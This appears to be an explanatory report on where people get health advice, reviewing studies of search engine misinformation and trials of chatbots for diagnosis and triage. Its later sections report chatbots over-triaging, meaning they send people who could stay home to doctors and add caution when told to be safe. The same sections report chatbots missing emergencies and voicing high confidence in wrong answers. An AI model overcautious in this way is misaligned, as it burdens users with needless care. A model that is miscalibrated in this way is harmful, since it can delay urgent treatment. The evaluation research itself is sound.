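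Later interviews with people who had much at stake give little support to that hope. In *Susceptibility of cancer patients and caregivers to online cancer misinformation*, most participants said they stayed on Google's first page. Patients tended to judge what they read by experience and common sense, while caregivers judged it by how the site looked. The undergraduates in *Undergraduate Students' Online Health Information-Seeking Behavior during the COVID-19 Pandemic* visited an average of about three pages per health topic. Of them, 81% said they cared how recent the information was, but 85% reported that its authors were anonymous or seemed unprofessional.

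People may check claims more when something prompts them to. After watching videos with false claims about COVID-19, participants in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* used fact-checking and government sites more than vaccine opponents' sites. However, the task may have encouraged them to search more carefully than they would at home.

It is also unclear how much checking would help. In *A user study on people's perception to the credibility of online health*, Fernández-Pichel, Bink and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people and found that their credibility judgments correlated with ratings made under formal guidelines. But Bink's participants rated 47% of the false results as credible and only 38% of the accurate ones, though they were judging short summaries rather than whole pages. People in Allam's experiment noticed some difference in quality, but they still gave a "like" in 65% of their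 ratings of anti-vaccine pages, compared with 83% for pages from the better sites.

### What search engines changed

After Wei's death, the Chinese government required search engines to clearly distinguish advertisements from other results. Google tells the people who rate its search results to hold health pages to a higher standard than most others. It has also added health panels with information checked by doctors, and an "About this result" feature that gives details about a page's source.

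Evidence that these changes improved people's decisions is limited. The Baltimore waiting-room trial found no clear benefit from Google's health features, but it tested diagnosis, and a panel might do more to correct a false belief about a treatment. The closest comparison is Bink's experiment, in which a correct extract raised accuracy by about 15 points. The same experiment suggests that a mistake in such a prominent place would do more damage than one further down the page.

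The best evidence on ranking comes from the group in Allam's study whose search engine included no anti-vaccine sites. The engine covered only government health agencies, certified health sites and similar sources, and people who used it knew more about vaccines and feared them less than people who used ordinary Google. This supports favouring authoritative sites, but Google's own changes may not have worked as well, because Google still has to search the whole web. In 2017, Pogacar and colleagues looked up Hoxsey therapy, an ineffective cancer treatment, and popular search engines returned both pages debunking it and pages explaining how it could help.

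Warning banners are another option, but *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* concludes that they may backfire. In one of its experiments, researchers placed a false result about COVID-19 vaccines for children in the first, second or third position on the page. The false result did not make people trust the accurate ones less.

### From a wrong belief to an illness

Estimating how many people false search results injure would require four numbers:

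Extra injuries = people who see mostly false results × increase in false beliefs × share who act on them × share of those who come to harm

The experiments measured only the increase in false beliefs. In Pogacar's study, mostly false results led to about 18 more answers per hundred that were the opposite of the truth. The researchers call these "harmful decisions", but nobody took or refused a treatment. The possible consequences also vary widely. Someone who wrongly believes that insoles help back pain may waste a little money. Alcohol withdrawal can be fatal, and someone who wrongly believes that benzodiazepines don't help could refuse treatment for it.

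Other research has the same gap. *Is googling risky?* (2023) discusses the harms of web search, but the experiments it cites on false health information measured knowledge, fears and answers to test questions. Even Wei's case does not show that a search result caused a death. Conventional treatments had already failed, so the therapy he found on Baidu wasted his family's money but may not have shortened his life.

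Following real patients would help, but the effect of searching is hard to isolate. *Online health information behaviour and its association with statin adherence* describes a study in which people at high risk of heart disease recorded the health information they came across over two months, so that researchers could compare it with whether they took their statins, which lower cholesterol. About 39% of participants had searched for health information online, and 40% had come across some without looking for it. Google was the most common source, and others included YouTube, Facebook and WhatsApp. If someone in such a study stopped taking statins, it would be hard to tell which source was responsible.

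The lack of illnesses and deaths traced to false information in search results is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A person who turns down a vaccine because of a web page may not fall ill until much later, and the medical record is unlikely to mention the page.

### Protections that depend on the page

A results page gives people several chances to catch a false claim. It shows which site each result comes from, the links may disagree, and a doubtful reader can open another one. Even the mostly false results pages in Pogacar's experiment had two accurate links, with at least one in the top three. Students who opened no links did worst on those pages. They got 14% of their answers right and gave the opposite of the truth in 55%, although they gave only 22 answers. These students may have been the least knowledgeable or least interested, so opening links may not explain the whole difference.

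Comparing links doesn't help if they share the same mistake. Liu and colleagues also simulated a more careful user, who went with the majority of the first three definite results instead of believing the first one. This barely improved accuracy on questions where the true answer was no.

A featured extract weakens these protections by putting one claim above the rest, and a chatbot's reply can remove them if it shows no sources. Many people would lose little, since most searchers seldom check who published a page. People who do compare sources would lose more, especially on questions where accurate and false pages appear side by side.

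## Do people decide better with a chatbot than with a search engine?

In Levine and Mehrotra's vignettes, searching the web slightly improved people's diagnoses but did not improve their triage. The best published test of whether chatbots do better is a British trial by Bean and colleagues, which compared people who used a chatbot with people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the others but were worse at naming what might be wrong.

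### The Oxford trial

Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The scenarios were based on bleeding on the brain, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stones, ulcerative colitis (an inflammatory bowel disease), anaemia, tinnitus, hay fever and a common cold. They included details that didn't matter, such as what the patient was studying, so participants had to work out which ones did. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. A participant's answer counted as relevant if it appeared on any of the four lists.

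Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults from an online research panel worked through up to two medical scenarios each for £2.25. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. They had to send at least one message per scenario, with no upper limit. The control group could use any method, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they thought relevant to that choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

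The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming at least one relevant condition (margin of error 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5% of the answers in each chatbot group named one. If the chatbot groups averaged a third, the odds ratio implies about 47% for the control group. The control group also did better at naming "red flag" conditions, the more serious possibilities on the doctors' lists.

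Participants chose the right level of care in about 43% of all answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The figure was 74% in Levine and Mehrotra's study, partly because its scoring merged neighbouring levels. None of the chatbot groups clearly differed from the control group, but with 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction. A large benefit from these chatbots is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

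The published margins of error are probably a little too narrow, since the analysis treats two answers from the same person as if they came from two people. The gap in naming conditions is large enough that it would still be clear with wider margins. A more serious limit is that the study used only ten cases, all common conditions, and Bean and colleagues accept that rarer ones might give a different result.

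People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, but the two groups were about equally confident in their own answers. So users' approval doesn't reliably show whether a chatbot has helped them.

Bean and colleagues put their conclusion more bluntly on their research group's website, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial doesn't fully support this, because the chatbot users did no worse at choosing care and no group had to rely on its own judgment alone.

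### Where the right answer got lost

When the researchers gave each model the full text of a scenario and asked it the participants' questions, its answers nearly always included a relevant condition, so the chatbots did not lack medical knowledge.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
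| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o scored 29 percentage points lower in conversations with users than when tested alone, and the users' final answers scored at least another 31 points lower.

Users caused much of the first drop by leaving out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In the other nine, the missing details never came up.

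The chatbots also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Some of the drop may be harmless, because the researchers had asked the model directly for relevant conditions, whereas a user who asks only whether to see a doctor can get sensible advice without a diagnosis.

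Two conversations about bleeding on the brain show how a user's omission and a chatbot's mistake can combine. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but only the user told to seek emergency care had mentioned the most important fact, that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o still failed the other user, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and because it could have asked how the headache began.

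The second drop is harder to blame on missing information, because the right answer was already on the screen. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, users wrote down a relevant condition after only about half of the GPT-4o conversations that mentioned one (34.5 out of 65.7). The chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant. Users therefore chose barely better than someone picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. People using a search engine have much the same difficulty with a results page.

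Command R+ mentioned the right condition in more conversations than the other two models did, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

The scoring may exaggerate the second drop. Participants had to justify their choice of care by naming conditions, so someone who wrote "the pain was sudden and severe" would have scored nothing. People who had just received advice from a chatbot may have felt less need to name a diagnosis than people who had been reading about diseases on a website. If so, part of the control group's lead comes from how people explained their choices.

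The choice of care followed a different pattern, because the models were often wrong even when tested without users. Llama 3 chose the right level of care in only 48.8% of those tests, so its users did not do much worse than the model alone. A model that judged urgency better could help users even if they behaved as before.

### Is the trial out of date or unfair to chatbots?

The most obvious objection is that the models are old. The trial ended in October 2024, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Bean and colleagues reply that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but that this may only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. As far as medical knowledge goes, they are right about diagnosis, because GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time and more knowledge could add about five points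 at most. But a newer model might also ask better questions or give clearer advice, and they do not address that possibility.

Companies can't answer this question by testing a new model on simulated patients. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong, whereas real people's answers varied.

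Another objection is that the participants were only pretending to be ill. The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in these. Role-play could make a chatbot look worse than it is, because a participant can't answer a good follow-up question about a symptom the scenario doesn't mention. It could also make the chatbot look better, since the participant has a written description to copy from.

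The payment was small and did not depend on giving a right answer, so some participants may have hurried. This was true of all four groups, but hurrying may have affected some more than others. A person who types a careless query into a search engine still gets a full page about headaches, while a chatbot that gets a short message has little information to base its answer on.

The control group could choose its own method, which matters more for the comparison with search. Some people relied on what they already knew, and a few used a chatbot anyway. Those who searched often ended up on the NHS website, which offers free and consistent advice on when to seek care. People in countries without such a site might do worse by searching, and a chatbot might compare better there. Bean and colleagues chose this design to learn what happens when people use a chatbot instead of their usual sources.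 The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a search engine.

### A larger trial without published results

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* made the direct comparison by randomly assigning 6,360 adults to a search engine or to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The design closely follows Levine and Mehrotra's, with 48 vignettes and answers collected before and after each person used the assigned tool. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 doctors and to four models working alone. With roughly 3,000 people in each group, the trial should detect a difference of about four percentage points, the size of the gain that Levine and Mehrotra found from searching.

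Huazhong University of Science and Technology lists the trial as running from 27 April to 1 July 2025. As of early December 2026, its results do not appear to have been published. There also appears to be no published trial from 2026 that gives members of the public a newer chatbot and compares their decisions with those of people who use a search engine.

One exclusion rule will be worth checking when the Chinese results come out. The researchers planned to drop people who finished implausibly fast, defined as under three minutes in the search group and under six in the chatbot group. Using a chatbot may well take longer, but if the stricter limit removes more careless people from the chatbot group, the groups will no longer be comparable and DeepSeek will look better than it should.

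### When researchers describe the symptoms

Kopka and colleagues tested both ChatGPT and the symptom checker Ada in their German trial. In March 2024 they showed 299 people a vignette, asked for a triage decision, showed them ChatGPT's reply and asked again. The share of correct decisions was 54.8% before people saw the reply and 54.2% after. In the other half of the trial, Ada raised accuracy by 11 percentage points.

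The researchers pasted the patient's whole description into ChatGPT themselves, so incomplete messages can't explain why it failed to help. Its effect varied with the type of case. The share of people who recognised an emergency rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but that is probably a change from 15 to 20 people out of 22, which could be due to chance. The share who recognised that a problem needed only self-care fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT, but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. Most participants were already inclined to send people with minor problems to a doctor, and ChatGPT reinforced that tendency.

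Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools. Some liked that Ada gave odds for each possible cause, such as 4 in 100 people with these symptoms, and noted that ChatGPT gave none. One person was fairly sure that a problem wasn't urgent but became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. People who felt overwhelmed by the information tended to choose urgent care so a doctor could sort it out. These interviews can't show how common such reactions are, but they suggest that a chatbot could improve its advice by giving the odds, even without more medical knowledge.

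The German trial had no group that used a search engine. It also used a version of ChatGPT that is now more than two years old, and participants couldn't ask it anything. It shows only that a full description of the symptoms wasn't enough to make that version useful for triage.

### Does it help if the chatbot asks the questions?

Doctors ask when the pain began, where it is, what makes it worse and what else has changed, so patients don't need to know which symptoms matter. Most chatbots let the user lead the conversation, and the incomplete messages in the Oxford trial suggest that this is a large part of the problem.

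The strongest evidence that it helps for a chatbot to ask questions comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people using the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. The participants described their own symptoms instead of role-playing. One version let the user lead. Two asked the standard questions that medical students learn, but one followed a fixed list and the other could skip irrelevant questions. The last two chose their own questions, and one of these also gave a provisional list of diagnoses after every message.

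The researchers scored the chatbot's diagnoses using the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. A panel of doctors reviewed 517 of these cases in detail. On average, the four versions that asked users questions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. An answer counted as right if the true diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

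The versions differed in their instructions, which told most of them to ask questions, so a company could get much of this benefit without waiting for a more capable model. Even a fixed list of questions worked better than letting the user lead the conversation.

*SymptomAI* measures the chatbot's list of diagnoses, though, not what users concluded from it. It shows that questions can reduce the first drop in accuracy in the Oxford trial, but it doesn't measure the second. It also has no group that used a search engine. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, so the scores leave out most people who stayed at home and got better. Breda and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

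*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate Google system, AMIE, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with it in the five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took a history, looked for gaps in it, summarised it and invited corrections before suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The final diagnosis, as recorded in the patient's notes eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

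These figures show that real patients can give a chatbot enough information to produce a good list of possible diagnoses when it questions them properly. But the 90% may be somewhat too high, because the doctors received the chatbot's list before the appointment, and it could have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. The same problem affects the finding that AMIE's lists and the doctors' were of similar quality. The doctors' plans for treatment and tests were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

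A doctor watched every conversation with AMIE and never had to stop one on safety grounds. With 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 in 100. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and patients known to be pregnant. Every patient had already decided to see a doctor, so the study can't show whether AMIE would help people make that decision.

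Some people may find a chatbot's questions annoying. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies of Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for missing details before it gives a full answer. The first study tested whether people value these questions even when they delay the answer by several messages. The largest randomly assigned 130 people to compare Wayfinding AI with an ordinary chatbot. It mainly examined which chatbot people prefer and how the conversations differ, but a preference for one chatbot doesn't show that it leads to better decisions.

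### What people do after the questions

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,470 adults in Portugal who used Ada through the app of the country's largest private hospital network. Participants said what care they planned to seek before answering Ada's questions and again after reading its report. The researchers then found out what the participants did, either from medical records or by asking them. A panel of doctors, who did not know what Ada had advised or what the participant had planned, judged which type of care each case needed.

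Among 363 people with full ratings, 30.0% had an appropriate plan before using Ada and 35.3% had one afterwards. The share with an inappropriate plan stayed at about 59%, while the share who were unsure fell. Yet the panel judged that Ada had recommended the right urgency in 77% of cases. The 35.3% and 77% figures measure slightly different things, because a plan could have the right urgency but involve a specialist when a GP would have been enough. Still, the gap resembles the second drop in the Oxford trial, and unlike that trial, this study used real patients.

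In a similar group of 382 people, 29.8% had made appropriate plans originally, but 64.4% ended up with appropriate care. Most of this improvement came after people had read the report and stated their new plan. The app then showed them a "What's next?" button with options such as booking a video consultation. The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these options changed people's minds or specialists had no free appointments.

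The study by Cotte and colleagues also covers a narrow group of users. Of the 33,746 people invited through the app, only 1,470 completed all the steps needed to enrol. The researchers could establish what 721 of them did next. They couldn't judge the 50 who managed their symptoms at home, because these people had no medical notes to review. But the results suggest that a chatbot might do more good by helping people book the right appointment than by explaining their symptoms more fully.

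### Which losses could a better chatbot prevent?

Research on health searches gave good reason to expect many of the failures in the Oxford trial. In the Dutch experiment, people who looked up a disease they already suspected did worse than people who looked up their symptoms. Some Oxford participants similarly asked a chatbot narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" In Levine and Mehrotra's study, only about one in five people whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after searching. The Oxford trial didn't record what people thought beforehand, so it can't show how many ignored the chatbot because they had already made up their minds. The German trial did record people's first decisions, and 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's reply kept theirs.

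Changing the chatbot can help even when the problem lies with the user. People will keep leaving out how quickly their symptoms began, but a chatbot can ask, and *SymptomAI* is good evidence that asking improves diagnosis. But Hua and colleagues found that newer models don't reliably ask unprompted, so developers will probably have to build the questions in.

Asking users for missing details would not by itself have put GPT-4o's users far ahead of the control group. Suppose GPT-4o had obtained every missing detail and mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations, the rate it achieved when tested alone. If users had still written down a relevant condition in only about half of those cases, at most 50% of final answers would have included one, compared with probably about 47% in the control group. To do clearly better than people using their usual sources, chatbot users would also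 have to recognise and accept more of the correct suggestions.

Better models could help with part of that. Suggesting fewer wrong conditions would leave the user less to sort through, and listing the most likely cause first, with the odds, would make the choice easier. Stronger models should also make fewer mistakes like the Australian phone number, and better judgment about urgency would reduce their own errors about the level of care. All of this is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on members of the public with a current chatbot. The closest evidence is the benefit from Ada, which gives odds but also differs from ChatGPT in many other ways.

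Some losses will probably remain no matter how good the model is. One Oxford participant appears to have deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Other users will read the right answer but prefer their own, as searchers do.

Questions could also do harm in an emergency, because each one delays the call for an ambulance. The evidence in favour of questioning is of little use for judging this risk, because the Boston clinic had screened out emergencies and Cotte and colleagues told participants not to use Ada in one. A man with a sudden, terrible headache needs a chatbot that asks how it began, then tells him to get help without further questions.

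## Do chatbots send people to care too late or too early?

Chatbots often advise users to call an ambulance, book an appointment or wait, so when they misjudge urgency, they can tell people to do the wrong thing. In 2026 several teams tested this advice on written cases, and surveys began to cover what users did next. Test results vary widely on how often chatbots miss emergencies. They are more consistent in showing that chatbots often recommend a doctor to people who could stay at home.

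### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as pulse and blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, with or without a sentence describing an obstacle to getting care, and with or without one in which family or friends played down the symptoms. This gave 960 replies.

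Each message told ChatGPT Health to use only the facts provided and to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors set the right answers using clinical guidelines. Half of the vignettes had two acceptable neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, which had a single right answer.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
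|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

In the 65% over-triage rate for people who could stay at home, any advice to see a doctor counts as an error, even advice to go within the next few weeks. The rate also comes from only four scenarios: a sore throat, harmless extra heartbeats, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor in 31 of the 32 replies about rectal bleeding, which many patients would want a doctor to check anyway.

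In these cases, ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than needed 95.3% of the time when it wasn't given measurements such as test results, and 34.4% of the time when it was. Most people who ask about a symptom at home have no test results, so the 95.3% figure may be closer to ordinary use.

### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The 52% rate of missed emergencies comes from 33 of 64 replies to four vignettes. The vignettes cover only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. All 33 of these replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

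The 16 variants make the sample look larger than it is. In the published reviews of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one referee pointed out that the replies varied little across the variants, so the study did not amount to 960 independent tests. Likewise, the 64 replies about emergencies cover only two illnesses.

ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest why its advice was wrong. It repeatedly treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In one version, the patient's measurements also pointed to approaching respiratory failure. With ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health often named the condition correctly but still advised waiting for an appointment.

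After the referees questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. It may be better at recognising dramatic emergencies than those that develop gradually, though six illnesses are too few to establish this.

Combining the two sets gives 33 misses in 192 replies, or 17%. Both the 52% and the 17% depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses.

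### When family or friends play down the symptoms

The study's other widely quoted number is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a reassuring sentence from family or friends, based on the 30 vignettes with two acceptable answers. ChatGPT Health's reply differed from its answer to the baseline version of the same case in 8 of 240 replies without the sentence and 32 of 240 with it. Those counts give a simple odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure, which has a margin of error from 3.7 to 36.6, is higher because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases.

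The odds ratio measures any change in the advice, including a change toward more urgent care. Of the 40 changed replies, 21 were less urgent than the baseline. Only 3 of the 480 replies fell below the lowest level the doctors considered safe. In urgent cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough slightly less often with the reassuring sentence (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. So reassurance can change ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, but the test doesn't show that reassurance makes the system miss clear emergencies.

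Race, gender and obstacles to care had no clear effect. The estimate for race is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the tool would probably perform worse in real use, because their vignettes were complete and well organised. But real users can answer the chatbot's questions, which the study's prompt did not allow.

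Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the baseline version of all 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and three variations, which rewrote the case in a patient's words, let the model answer freely, or did both. Two language models then converted the free answers to the original four levels.

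| Message and answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter for the answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the emergency in 8 of 48 replies. All eight were about asthma without measurements. These results don't show that newer models have cut the miss rate from 52% to 17%, because the replication used only the baseline variants. ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four baseline variants. That was partly luck, because the baseline was the only one of the 16 variants of asthma without measurements that it got right.

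An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that the other variants can matter. They gave two models all 16 variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 16 times. So ChatGPT Health is not the only model with a high miss rate on these cases, though some models avoid it.

The 50% miss rate for free answers may partly reflect how the answers were scored. In every apparent miss, the language models that scored the answers placed the advice at "within 24 to 48 hours". But a typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", and the scoring models were instructed to ignore conditional advice. When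 the models that wrote the replies had to answer the same messages with one letter, they chose the emergency department in every ketoacidosis case.

About 60% of all the free answers to messages in a patient's wording gave advice that depended on a fact the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one reply can't show what the model would advise once the patient responds.

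The replication shows that the measured miss rate depends heavily on the format, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe. Each format produced new replies, so the researchers can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how they scored it. They also tested the underlying models without ChatGPT Health's software. One doctor on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but that sample is too small to establish much.

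Conditional advice also works only if the user carries it out. Someone with ketoacidosis may have no way to test for ketones, or may feel too ill to read the whole answer and so remember only "get seen today". In the Oxford trial, people often failed to use a chatbot's correct suggestions. Neither the original test nor the replication included users.

The right answer for asthma is also uncertain. The doctor who checked the replication's replies did not agree that an emergency visit was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. The original team's case for emergency care is stronger in the version with measurements, which showed that the patient's oxygen was low and carbon dioxide had begun to build up. If the asthma cases were borderline, most of the 33 errors would be much less alarming.

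### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of psychiatric cases, found that the chatbots rarely missed emergencies and were strongly biased towards urgency. It used 112 vignettes covering conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. A language model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and another language model turned each one into a user's message.

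The chatbots advised less urgent care than was needed in 23 of 415 replies to emergencies (5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%). All 23 replies advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The explanations often described the person as getting much worse, but gave the lack of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots did worst when the right advice was to see someone within a week. They gave that advice in 19.6% of replies and recommended faster care in the other 80.4%. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to recommend overly urgent care more often. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that most of the chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency but differed in where they set the cutoffs between levels.

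The clinicians who rated the vignettes disagreed too, particularly about the middle levels. On average, two clinicians chose the same level for a vignette 63.1% of the time. Some of the apparent over-triage may therefore be reasonable caution. But even on the vignettes where most clinicians agreed, chatbots still did worst at the one-week level.

Letting the chatbots answer freely did not increase the share of missed emergencies here, unlike in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test. This may be because the prompt called for a single sentence that included the timing of any assessment, which left little room for conditional advice.

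The messages were far more complete than most real ones. Their median length was 564 words, and they included every fact needed for triage. People in a psychiatric crisis may leave out the most important fact or not realise that they are ill. The 5.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots handle brief messages. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and the company paid for the clinicians' ratings.

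Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and checked whether a banner offering a crisis line appeared. It appeared in only 41 of 224 replies. In one scenario, in which the person had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Normal laboratory results are no reason to withhold a crisis line. But the banner was separate from the advice, so its absence doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health told these people to wait.

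The chatbots' stated confidence would not have helped users spot the errors. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 answers that missed an emergency. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong.

### Newer models and missing facts

CARE-BENCH, the test in which models rarely asked for missing information, also measures whether models misjudge how urgently someone needs care. Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from real medical conversations and similar sources, and revealed the facts of each case in up to three stages. The models answered in their own words at each stage, and GPT-5.5 classified each reply as asking for information or recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

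The urgent category includes same-day care, so a reply such as "get seen today" counts as urgent. The results below come from 269 stages that Hua and colleagues kept for the final test. "Needless advice" means recommending a health professional when the right reply was to ask for more information or suggest self-care. The columns marked "with instruction" show results when the prompt included an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action.

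| Model | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | Needless advice, no instruction | Needless advice, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

The instruction led all three models to miss fewer urgent cases but give more needless advice to seek care. Gemini Pro gave much less needless advice than the other two but missed far more urgent cases.

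The exact numbers are uncertain. Only 51 stages were urgent, so GPT-5.5's 9.8% miss rate comes from five misses. Hua and colleagues limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off advice at the end of 9% of them. Still, CARE-BENCH suggests that making chatbots answer with a letter and leaving out a same-day category don't fully explain why they miss urgent cases.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest models in any of these tests, and companies have since released stronger ones. But newer models do not necessarily triage better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions of four chatbots and found only small increases and decreases in how many emergencies they caught. Product design may also matter. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a result for OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, which missed 12.5% of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test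 and none when measurements were available.

In ordinary use, chatbots will probably recommend more care than people need much more often than they miss emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people ask about symptoms, of whom 5 have a life-threatening illness and 500 need only self-care. At its published error rates, ChatGPT Health would tell two or three of the 5 that they could wait a day or two, and about 325 of the 500 that they should see a doctor. The missed emergencies could still cause most of the harm, because one of them can do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary appointments.

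### Needless tests and medicines

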